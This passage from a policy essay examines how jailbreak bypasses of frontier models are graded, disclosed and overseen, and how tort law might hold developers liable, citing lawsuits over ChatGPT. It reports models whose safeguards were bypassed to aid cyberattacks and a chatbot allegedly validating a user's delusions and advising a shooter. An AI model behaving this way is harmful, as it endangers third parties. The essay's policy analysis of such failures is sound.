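Good contacts with developers only partly solve the problem. Gleave's organisation tests models before release and knows people at most of the large developers. The developers listen to its findings, but they dispute the severity, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act.

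### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

A bypass's severity grade can determine how quickly a developer responds. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of bypass as soon as someone confirms the severity. Its example is a bypass that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. If Anthropic confirms the severity itself, it also decides when its promise takes effect. A low grade also helps its reputation, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks.

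A published scale makes it harder to choose a convenient grade. Anthropic's draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, has four axes:

- Capability gain measures how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 means that the model gives expert-level output, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences. The score falls if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the few outputs that work.
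- Breadth measures how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score 0.

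Raters add up the scores to reach one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical bypass would be 125 times as serious as a low one, and a rater who was off by one level would misjudge the seriousness by a factor of five.

Raters may not lower the initial score, which prevents a company from calculating a high score and then arguing it down. They may raise it if they think it underestimates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix or because attackers could combine the bypass with another unrepaired one.

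However, the floor does not constrain the four scores that go into the sum, and a developer that grades its own model assigns those too. Capability gain matters most, because a zero there ends the scoring and makes the bypass CJS-0, even if the technique is public, works on the first try and covers every kind of cyberattack. According to Anthropic, weaker models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report on Fable 5. If raters accepted that test as a measure of the whole technique, they would rate the finding that led to the model's withdrawal as informational. If they thought the technique might also work on harder flaws, they could give the same report a much higher level.

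### When rivals change the score

Anthropic's examples about the software flaw Log4Shell show that capability gain depends on what other tools can do. In two of them, a model whose safeguards have been bypassed finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can, and raters would treat the bypass as serious. In the third, a present-day model finds the same flaw, and the bypass is rated CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the flaw.

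The lower score makes sense here because scanners help defenders find and patch Log4Shell, which leaves fewer targets for an attacker who learns of it today. But Anthropic's baseline also includes other widely available AI models, and those can improve without making anyone safer.

Suppose a bypass of company A's model is rated high in March because no other model can do the same work. In May, company B releases an equally capable model with almost no cyber safeguards. An attacker can now get the same output from B's model, so a new assessment of A's bypass could give CJS-0 even though A has fixed nothing. If B later adds strong safeguards, A's bypass may become serious again. The floor does not clearly prevent this, because it limits how raters adjust a single assessment, and Anthropic measures capability gain anew each time.

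*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports such gaps between developers. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to bypass each one reliably. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for less than $300. Anthropic's draft does not settle whether raters should treat an ability as "available" when an attacker must first bypass another company's safeguards to get it. If they should, the model that is cheapest to bypass would set the baseline for every model of similar ability.

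An engineer deciding what to repair first can reasonably judge a bypass against the tools available now, since fixing developer A's bypass would do little to stop attackers who can use developer B's model. But the resulting score is a poor measure of how careful A has been. Raters could publish two scores, one against the tools available when A released its model and one against the tools available now. Readers could then tell whether a bypass had become less serious because of something A did.

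Other scales treat the spread of a bypass differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* page, from a programme that rewards researchers for finding AI flaws, scores bypass methods from 0 to 10. A quarter of the score is the share of tested developers whose models are vulnerable. Other things being equal, a method that works on the models of all five developers tested scores two points higher than one that works on only one developer's models (10 × 0.25 × 0.8). On Anthropic's scale, the capability gain could instead fall to zero if the same output were available from five companies.

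Ben Hayum's June paper for CNAS proposed that the US government rate bypasses on how widely the method works, whether it holds up in long tasks that the model does by itself, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain the method. This scale gives more weight to long tasks than Anthropic's does, which would have helped officials distinguish the UK AI Security Institute's reliable bypass for single questions from its less reliable one for longer work. Hayum also counts abilities that are already available as less dangerous, so his baseline also moves as more abilities become available.

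The industry has moved closer to a common scale since the summer. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The rating is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. A shared industry rating would stop each developer from inventing its own terms, but the companies would still control the rules that apply to their own models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary on Anthropic's draft, warned that this kind of ownership would damage a scale's credibility, and suggested that a body such as OWASP, a software-security non-profit, should run it.

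### Grades from outside the companies

Outsiders already grade developers, but they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, judges companies as a whole. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded each company on six subjects, using 37 indicators, which each expert could weight freely. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept individual grades confidential. Overall scores use the American grade scale, where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

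| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
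| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the grades do not reflect how the company handled that bypass. They are also too broad to settle a dispute over reporting. Bug bounties are one of six indicators under risk assessment, where Google DeepMind earned the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google offers researchers no dedicated route for reporting bypasses. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

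The index is more informative about who makes decisions inside each company. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and it found no clear sign of which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives. Letting internal reviewers halt a release without executive approval would be a more modest reform than using an outside judge. It would take the judgement away from the people responsible for sales, though the reviewers would still work for the company.

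Some outside graders test the models themselves. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from the testing firm Gray Swan, has 78 model reports and includes tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on 54 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they do not end up in training data. In its November reports, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7 percent chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers' system cards rarely allow such a comparison, because each developer chooses its own tests. But a success rate does not measure how much harm the answers could do, so this kind of testing can replace only part of a developer's judgement.

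### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software companies also used to have more control over who learned of their flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited period to repair it, and the researcher then publishes. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has acted as an intermediary. It accepts reports, arranges repairs when a flaw affects several companies, and issues a public advisory after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the system as a compromise reached after a long struggle between researchers and companies. The feature most important to their argument is that no company can keep a finding secret forever, which gives companies a reason to repair flaws quickly.

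Anthropic follows these norms when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy says the company aims to tell maintainers as soon as possible and to send reports at a pace they can handle. Anthropic (2026) explains on a public dashboard that outside security firms help check Claude's findings and that maintainers have time to prepare a fix before the details become public. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws in its own computer systems, supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also says Anthropic will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. The NDA for Anthropic's biology bounty is much stricter than either policy.

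The comparison with software is limited because a patch usually removes a flaw from every updated computer, while a retrained classifier may block one version of a bypass and miss a reworded one. Publishing the method after a fix can therefore give attackers a starting point. To address this, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs continue to cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after the repair or a reasonable delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers earlier.

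They also want developers to publish grading rules detailed enough for an expert to apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled that expert, its leaders would have to sign off and the decision would appear in published statistics. A developer could do all of this without waiting for a new institution.

### The proposed clearing house

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to handle reports of bypasses. Suppose a researcher finds a method that works on models from three companies. At present, the researcher has to find three reporting channels, meet three sets of terms and persuade three companies that the problem is serious. With a clearing house, the researcher would prove their identity and submit the method once. Specialists would check the outputs and grade the bypass on a common scale. All three companies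 and the relevant government bodies would learn of it at the same time and have the same limited period to respond.

The clearing house would also help the companies share repairs, for example by hosting data for training classifiers. After the deadline, the researcher could publish and be credited, and would receive a reward from a fund paid for by the developers. The public would see how many bypasses each model had, how serious they were and how long the repairs took.

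The Frontier Model Forum already has a narrower version of such cooperation, an agreement that lets its members share information about bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use it more and to publish how much they use it. However, an exchange among developers does not give independent researchers a way to take part, and it need not include companies outside the forum.

In July, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. Researchers can therefore use an intermediary with decades of experience instead of waiting for a new one. But the tool is at an early stage, and although CERT/CC can tell a developer that its model has a bypass, the developer still has to build the fix and can choose not to engage with the report.

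CNAS would give a similar role to the government. Hayum recommends that CAISI and the NSA set up a permanent process to receive bypasses. The two agencies would reproduce each bypass and its variants, test them on models across the industry, assess the severity and decide when publication is safe. They would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Government specialists could use classified information about real attackers, which a private clearing house might lack. Researchers abroad, or those who distrust the NSA, might prefer to report elsewhere.

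Either body would hold a valuable collection of working attacks. If someone stole it, criminals could gain methods against many models at once, whereas a theft from one developer today would mostly expose attacks on that developer's own models. That is a reason to limit what the clearing house stores and who can see it. Its funding also needs care, because developers that paid for the rewards could try to influence the grades.

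### What government testers can and cannot do

Government institutes have the expertise to judge bypasses and, unlike a company's staff, have no product to sell. They can sometimes examine a model before the public does. According to CNAS, in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These institutes can find weaknesses that a developer missed and check whether a fix works.

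Government testers depend largely on developers' cooperation for access. Anthropic launched Fable 5 while the UK institute's red team was still extending its attack, and did not have to wait for the result. The public learned of the team's progress from Anthropic's system card, and CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards was also reported in Anthropic's words. Testers in this position can inform the decision to release a model but cannot make it.

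The White House has not changed this arrangement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that its finished framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities is voluntary. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the government was not releasing it publicly. Outside researchers therefore cannot compare a developer's safeguards with the government's expectations, or check whether officials treat competing companies alike.

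The US Commerce Department contains both CAISI, which can test safeguards but cannot forbid a release, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforced the June export controls. The department therefore has the expertise and the enforcement power, but no published rule connects a test result to a decision.

Some proposals would create that connection. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that "companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous". It proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance while the companies were still deciding. This could have changed what happened in June, because an examiner at Anthropic could have seen Amazon's report as soon as it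 arrived and tested Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. An institution that can evaluate a model cannot necessarily block its release, so a developer could support this proposal and still expect to make the final decision.

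### How an outside judge could go wrong

An independent grade can still be inaccurate. Resilient Cyber gives the example of CVSS, the software scale that AI developers now want to imitate. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines. The scores measure how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system is exposed to attackers. The commentary cites research that found severity scores alone were no better than chance for choosing which flaws to fix. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced the CVSS-based deadlines with a method that considers more of the circumstances.

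Bypass scores could fail in the same way. Bypassing a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than using the same method on a model that can control a company's servers, but none of Anthropic's four axes measures what the model can access. An outside grader might know even less about that access than the developer, which can see how customers have connected the model to their systems.

Outside graders can also disagree with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards held in FAR.AI's July tests, but five days after FAR.AI published the results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal bypass that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Both results can be correct if the testers had different budgets or methods, but if a regulator relied on only one, its conclusion about OpenAI's safeguards would depend on which one it used.

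The organisations that grade developers also have interests. The Future of Life Institute's indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks partly for disagreeing with a campaign. Resilient Cyber recommends OWASP's scoring project as the best home for a bypass scale, and Resilient Cyber's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Its other founders include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA. The field is small enough that a panel with no ties to developers, testers or governments might lack the necessary knowledge. Published rules and a right of appeal are probably more realistic protections than perfect independence.

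Publication can also help attackers, even when the grader withholds the method. Anyone who reads FAR.AI's leaderboard learns that two well-known models are cheap to bypass, and criminals may then concentrate on those models. A table of average repair times would also show them how long a new method is likely to last. But customers and regulators need the same information to put pressure on the weakest developers. A grader can reduce the danger by giving a company advance notice and reporting results by broad category. It cannot remove the danger entirely, because attackers can pick targets using the same comparison that a hospital uses to choose a model.

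The most damaging objection developers can raise is that in June the government acted as an outside judge and forced a model offline worldwide without publishing its evidence or a standard for severity. Supporters of outside judgement can cite CNAS, which blamed the lack of an established process and recommended that the response match the assessed risk. With such a process, Anthropic could have contested a specific score, and officials would have had to explain why a repair was not enough. A voluntary framework that the government keeps secret gives neither side that protection, so a developer that reports a bypass still cannot predict whether officials will ask for a patch or a shutdown.

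## The case for letting liability law set the standard

Courts already judge companies whose products help someone do harm, and they publish their reasons, so other companies can see what went wrong. Supporters of liability want judges and juries to develop the standard of care for AI developers in the same way. The developer would decide whether to release a model, and would pay damages if that decision was careless and someone was harmed as a result. This needs no new agency or agreed severity scale, and it gives the developer, which knows the most about the model, a financial reason to act on what it knows.

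Suppose a developer releases a model even though its testers have found a working bypass of its safeguards. Two weeks later, a criminal uses that bypass to break into a hospital's network. The hospital loses $20 million, and a patient is seriously injured because staff cannot open the patient's records. In the United States, where state courts make most of this law, the hospital and the patient could both sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm of a kind the law compensates.

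### Duty to a stranger

American courts usually start from the rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. They also hold that people generally have no duty to control others or to rescue strangers. The hospital would rely on the first rule, because the developer built and sold the tool with a weakness it knew about, while the developer would rely on the second, because a criminal did the harm.

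Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, and OpenAI has argued in the resulting lawsuits that it owed no duty. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the company told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The comparison goes back to *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to protect the person a patient has threatened.

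Even if OpenAI wins on this point, the victim of a known bypass could bring a different claim. A company may have no duty to help people by telling the police about a dangerous user, but this claim would concern the company's own act of selling a product with a known weakness.

In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court ruled that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because so many steps separated the makers from the victims. The developer of a hosted model is closer to the crime because it serves the criminal directly, and it can check each request and close the account.

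### Breach and the Hand formula

A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

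*B* < *PL*

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* should stand for the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that the developer needs three weeks to close its bypass, and that waiting would cost $30 million in lost profit and lost benefit to users. If it releases the model immediately and fixes the bypass afterwards, there is a 4 percent chance that a criminal will use the bypass for an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The attack would do $500 million of harm, so the expected harm is $20 million. That is less than the cost of waiting, so on this comparison the developer may release the model.

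But the developer could send every request of the affected kind to an older model for those three weeks. That would cost $6 million and prevent three quarters of the expected harm, or $15 million, so the formula requires it. Waiting instead would cost another $24 million and prevent only the remaining $5 million. A jury could find the developer negligent for not sending those requests to the older model and still find it reasonable to have released the new one.

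If the bypass were universal, the answer could change. If the chance of an attack rose to 10 percent and blocking one kind of request prevented only a fifth of the harm, waiting would be the cheapest option overall, as the table shows (in millions of dollars).

| Option | Cost of precaution | Expected harm, narrow bypass | Total, narrow | Expected harm, universal bypass | Total, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
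| Release at once | 0 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Release, affected requests blocked | 6 | 5 | 11 | 40 | 46 |
| Wait three weeks | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The parties would dispute every number. The developer's lost revenue, for example, is a poor measure of *B*, because if customers buy from a rival for three weeks, the rival gains much of what the developer loses. Juries rarely see the formula. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the lawyers argue about likelihood, severity and cost in ordinary language. A developer's safety case would be an obvious exhibit, because it contains the company's own estimate of the risk, made before the attack.

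### The weight of industry custom

The developer could also argue that every company in its industry releases models with some bypasses. Hand rejected this kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available precaution. A court can therefore treat custom as evidence of reasonable care and still find that the custom itself was careless.

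Industry custom carries more weight against a company that falls below it. Someone harmed through a weakly guarded model could therefore use the gaps that FAR.AI found between leading models to argue that better safeguards were available and affordable. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND report by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, similarly warns that developers who do not follow the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorous red-teaming, may substantially increase their exposure to lawsuits.

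### When the harm is rare and enormous

The Hand formula requires an estimate of *P*, and experts may differ by a factor of a hundred on the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion. At a probability of one in a thousand, *PL* is $1 billion, and the developer should probably delay. At one in a hundred thousand, *PL* is $10 million, and a long delay would be hard to justify. A jury would have little basis for choosing between these probabilities, and since it would hear the case after the disaster, it might find the higher one more believable than it should.

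The formula also fails as a deterrent when the loss exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose the developer can pay at most $100 billion. If the $1 trillion disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening, society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $100 million. The formula requires a precaution that costs $300 million, yet the company saves $200 million on average by skipping it and accepting the risk of bankruptcy. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insured, but insurers would also have trouble covering $1 trillion.

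### Causation and the criminal's own act

The hospital must next prove that the release caused its loss. The criminal's deliberate act does not automatically break the causal link. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that many judges follow, a third person's crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime made the defendant's conduct negligent. A known bypass seems to fit this rule well, since the danger of leaving it open is that criminals will use it.

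California's AB 316 bars another defence. According to the law firm O'Melveny, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its own conduct did not cause the harm.

A developer's most promising argument against causation is that the criminal would have succeeded anyway. It could cite evidence like Anthropic's finding that many weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Suppose a criminal would have succeeded 60 percent of the time with other tools and 90 percent of the time with the bypassed model. The model then accounts for a third of the successful attacks (30 out of 90). That is too low for a civil plaintiff, who must usually show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause. On this evidence alone every victim would lose, including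 the third who would not have been harmed without the bypass. Victims would win only if the model had more than doubled the criminal's chance of success.

Some courts ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which gives a jury more discretion. CyberScoop reports that a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University uses the phrase "substantial factor" about ChatGPT.

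Either test requires evidence of what the criminal asked and what the model answered. Courts can order a developer to hand over its records. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation refused to keep all of the killer's ChatGPT conversations sealed. But a company generally has to preserve records only once it expects a lawsuit, and by then it may have deleted the relevant logs.

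### Which losses count

The patient could recover compensation for the injury. The hospital is less certain to recover its losses, because courts often reject negligence claims by strangers for purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income when a gas leak drove residents from their neighbourhood, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property. Courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property.

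Much of the harm from cyberattacks is financial, so a developer may be liable for far less than the attack cost its victims. The developer then has reason to consider only a smaller *L* than the one in the Hand formula, even for attacks of ordinary size.

### Design defect and the safer alternative

The victims could also sue under product liability, which depends more on the product's safety than on the care its maker took. Courts have long let bystanders as well as buyers bring such claims. A court would first have to decide whether a hosted model is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

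In many states, a plaintiff who says a design is defective must describe a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger. California also lets a jury weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits were greater. That rule is important here because the developer has test results that the victim lacks.

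For a bypass, the alternative design could be a wider safety margin, stricter identity checks or an older model for some requests. A plaintiff might cite the classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report, because the company had it working within three weeks. Anthropic could reply that the classifier also blocked harmless coding work more often, and that a safer design has to keep most of the product's usefulness. The plaintiff might also be unable to use the classifier as evidence, because federal courts do not let a plaintiff prove a defect with a repair made after the injury, although they may admit the repair to show that it was feasible. California courts admit later repairs in strict product liability cases.

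### What the disclosure does in court

A system card is the developer's statement, so a plaintiff can normally use it as evidence against the company. How much it proves depends on what it discloses. Anthropic's report that Trajectory Labs had obtained a Firefox exploit under Fable 5's safeguards shows that the company knew of one such strategy before launch. If a criminal used the same strategy, Anthropic could hardly argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Anthropic's general admission that it probably could not prevent every universal bypass proves much less. In either case, the plaintiff would still have to prove that releasing the model was unreasonable.

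Proof that a developer knew of a bypass can also increase the award. Many states allow punitive damages on top of compensation if the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. The legal scholars whom Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". But a system card that describes long red-teaming, a wide safety margin and a plan for repairs is also evidence of care.

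In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that a product was dangerous because its maker did not explain a risk. Disclosure can defeat such a claim from a customer who could have acted on the warning, for example by not connecting the model to sensitive systems. A vague or hard-to-find warning could instead support the claim. Warnings do little about criminal misuse, since the criminal wants the dangerous output and the victim, such as a hospital, may never have used the model. A stranger who has neither read the disclosure nor accepted the developer's terms has not agreed to bear the risk.

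Disclosure is most useful to a developer accused of deceiving the public. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies unfounded claims of safety as the main charge. The states allege that some guardrails are easy to get around and that OpenAI should have known of the dangers from whistleblowers and its own internal watchdogs. Florida's Attorney General had sued in June under the state's law against deceptive trade practices, alleging that OpenAI acted "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". A company that had plainly described the limits of its safeguards could answer the charge of deception more easily, but the description would also help a plaintiff in a negligence suit prove what the company knew.

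### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if releasing it was reasonable. In the worked example with the narrow bypass, the cheapest option was to release the model with some requests blocked, which left $5 million of expected harm. A developer that expected courts to get the facts right would choose that option under either negligence or strict liability. But victims would bear the remaining $5 million under negligence, while strict liability would shift it to the developer, which would then have to count it when deciding whether the product was worth selling.

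Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the fullest argument for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A negligence plaintiff has to identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken. Weil thinks this is too narrow for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and still create a serious risk. Courts would be unlikely to ask whether the company should have built or released the system at all.

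Weil would treat training and releasing such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts already treat blasting. An activity generally qualifies if it poses a highly significant risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Anthropic's admission about universal bypasses supports the first condition, at least for a model that could do great harm without safeguards. The second condition is harder to meet because using chatbots is common, although training a frontier model is not.

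Weil also proposes a way to deter judgment-proof companies. In the earlier example, the developer would not bear $900 million of the expected loss from a $1 trillion disaster. Suppose the same carelessness also had a 5 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that the company could afford to pay for. Weil would let courts add punitive damages after the smaller accident to cover the missing $900 million. Here the damages would be $18 billion, because a 5 percent chance of paying $18 billion is an expected cost of $900 million. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the disaster.

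The calculation depends on the same uncertain probabilities as the Hand formula. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $500 million of harm, $18 billion in punitive damages would be 36 times the compensation, so Weil's approach would probably need legislation.

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, argued for negligence liability on the grounds that it directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems and the choices they make. A court applying it would ask who knew of the bypass, what they tried and why they released the model. Under strict liability, the court could award compensation without answering these questions, so other developers would learn little about how to avoid similar accidents.

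Supporters of a negligence standard can add that developers receive only part of the benefit their models produce. A company that had to pay for all the harm its model caused, but could not charge for all the benefit, might withhold a model that helped society on balance. This concern is reasonable for a model that repairs software used by millions of people, but weaker when a model's main customers pay its full value.

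In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi favoured strict liability for AI in the near term because society did not yet depend on AI as it depends on ordinary software. As that dependence grew, Choi thought courts should move towards negligence, or towards the professional standard they apply to doctors where experts disagree about good practice. The professional standard gives much more weight to custom than Hand did, so it would favour an industry that routinely released models with known bypasses.

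The RAND report concluded, without choosing between the two rules, that careless developers already face substantial liability. It also found considerable uncertainty about how courts would apply existing law to AI. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a way to remove some of that uncertainty. Private bodies licensed and supervised by the government would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A victim of a known bypass would then depend on how strict the certifier had been.

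### The lawsuits so far

Most of the suits pending against AI developers in December 2026 concern people who used an ordinary chatbot. None of the leading cases depends on a bypass that the developer had described in a system card, but several test parts of the argument.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued on 26 August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In a version of the safer-alternative argument, they alleged that OpenAI blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm.

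On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, acknowledging that they can be less reliable in long conversations. The post appeared after Adam's death, so it could not have warned his family. Its value as evidence of what OpenAI knew depends on when the company learned of the weakness. In its formal answer in November, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and got around its safety measures. That defence could hurt the company if a jury concluded that it already knew how easily users could get around them.

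*Raine* concerns harm to a user, not misuse against others. No criminal intervened between the model and the death, and OpenAI can rely on the terms of use that its user accepted. The hospital in the earlier example would have a harder time proving causation, but OpenAI could not hold the hospital to those terms.

At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with other suits that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases. In October, Bernard and Hendrix reported that lawyers expected four new suits to join the proceeding.

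One of the coordinated cases also involved a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates have sued OpenAI. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the company failed to stop the federal suit by Soelberg's estate. The claim by Adams's estate is closer to the hospital's, because she was the victim of another person's use of the product.

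The largest group of claims over harm to others comes from the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In early September, witnesses announced 30 further suits, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss that month (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026) and asked for dismissal again on 7 December.

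OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the killer's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. A jury could take these figures as proof that the safeguards worked, but it could also ask why OpenAI did nothing more after its model had refused the same person so many times. OpenAI therefore needs the court to accept that it had no duty to warn.

The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of two men killed in the Florida State University shooting, sued OpenAI in May. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT advised the gunman on timing, location and weapons, and that OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes the company's request that a federal court dismiss the suit, which argues that OpenAI could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI also relies on the First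 Amendment. The widow replied in October that free speech does not protect the company's conduct. If a court treated a model's answers as protected speech, negligence claims over bypasses could fail before anyone considered how careful the developer had been.

A court can also act before all the harm is done. In April a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), a California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May. This works when the victim can identify the dangerous user, but a hospital facing an unknown attacker cannot.

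### Illinois SB 3444

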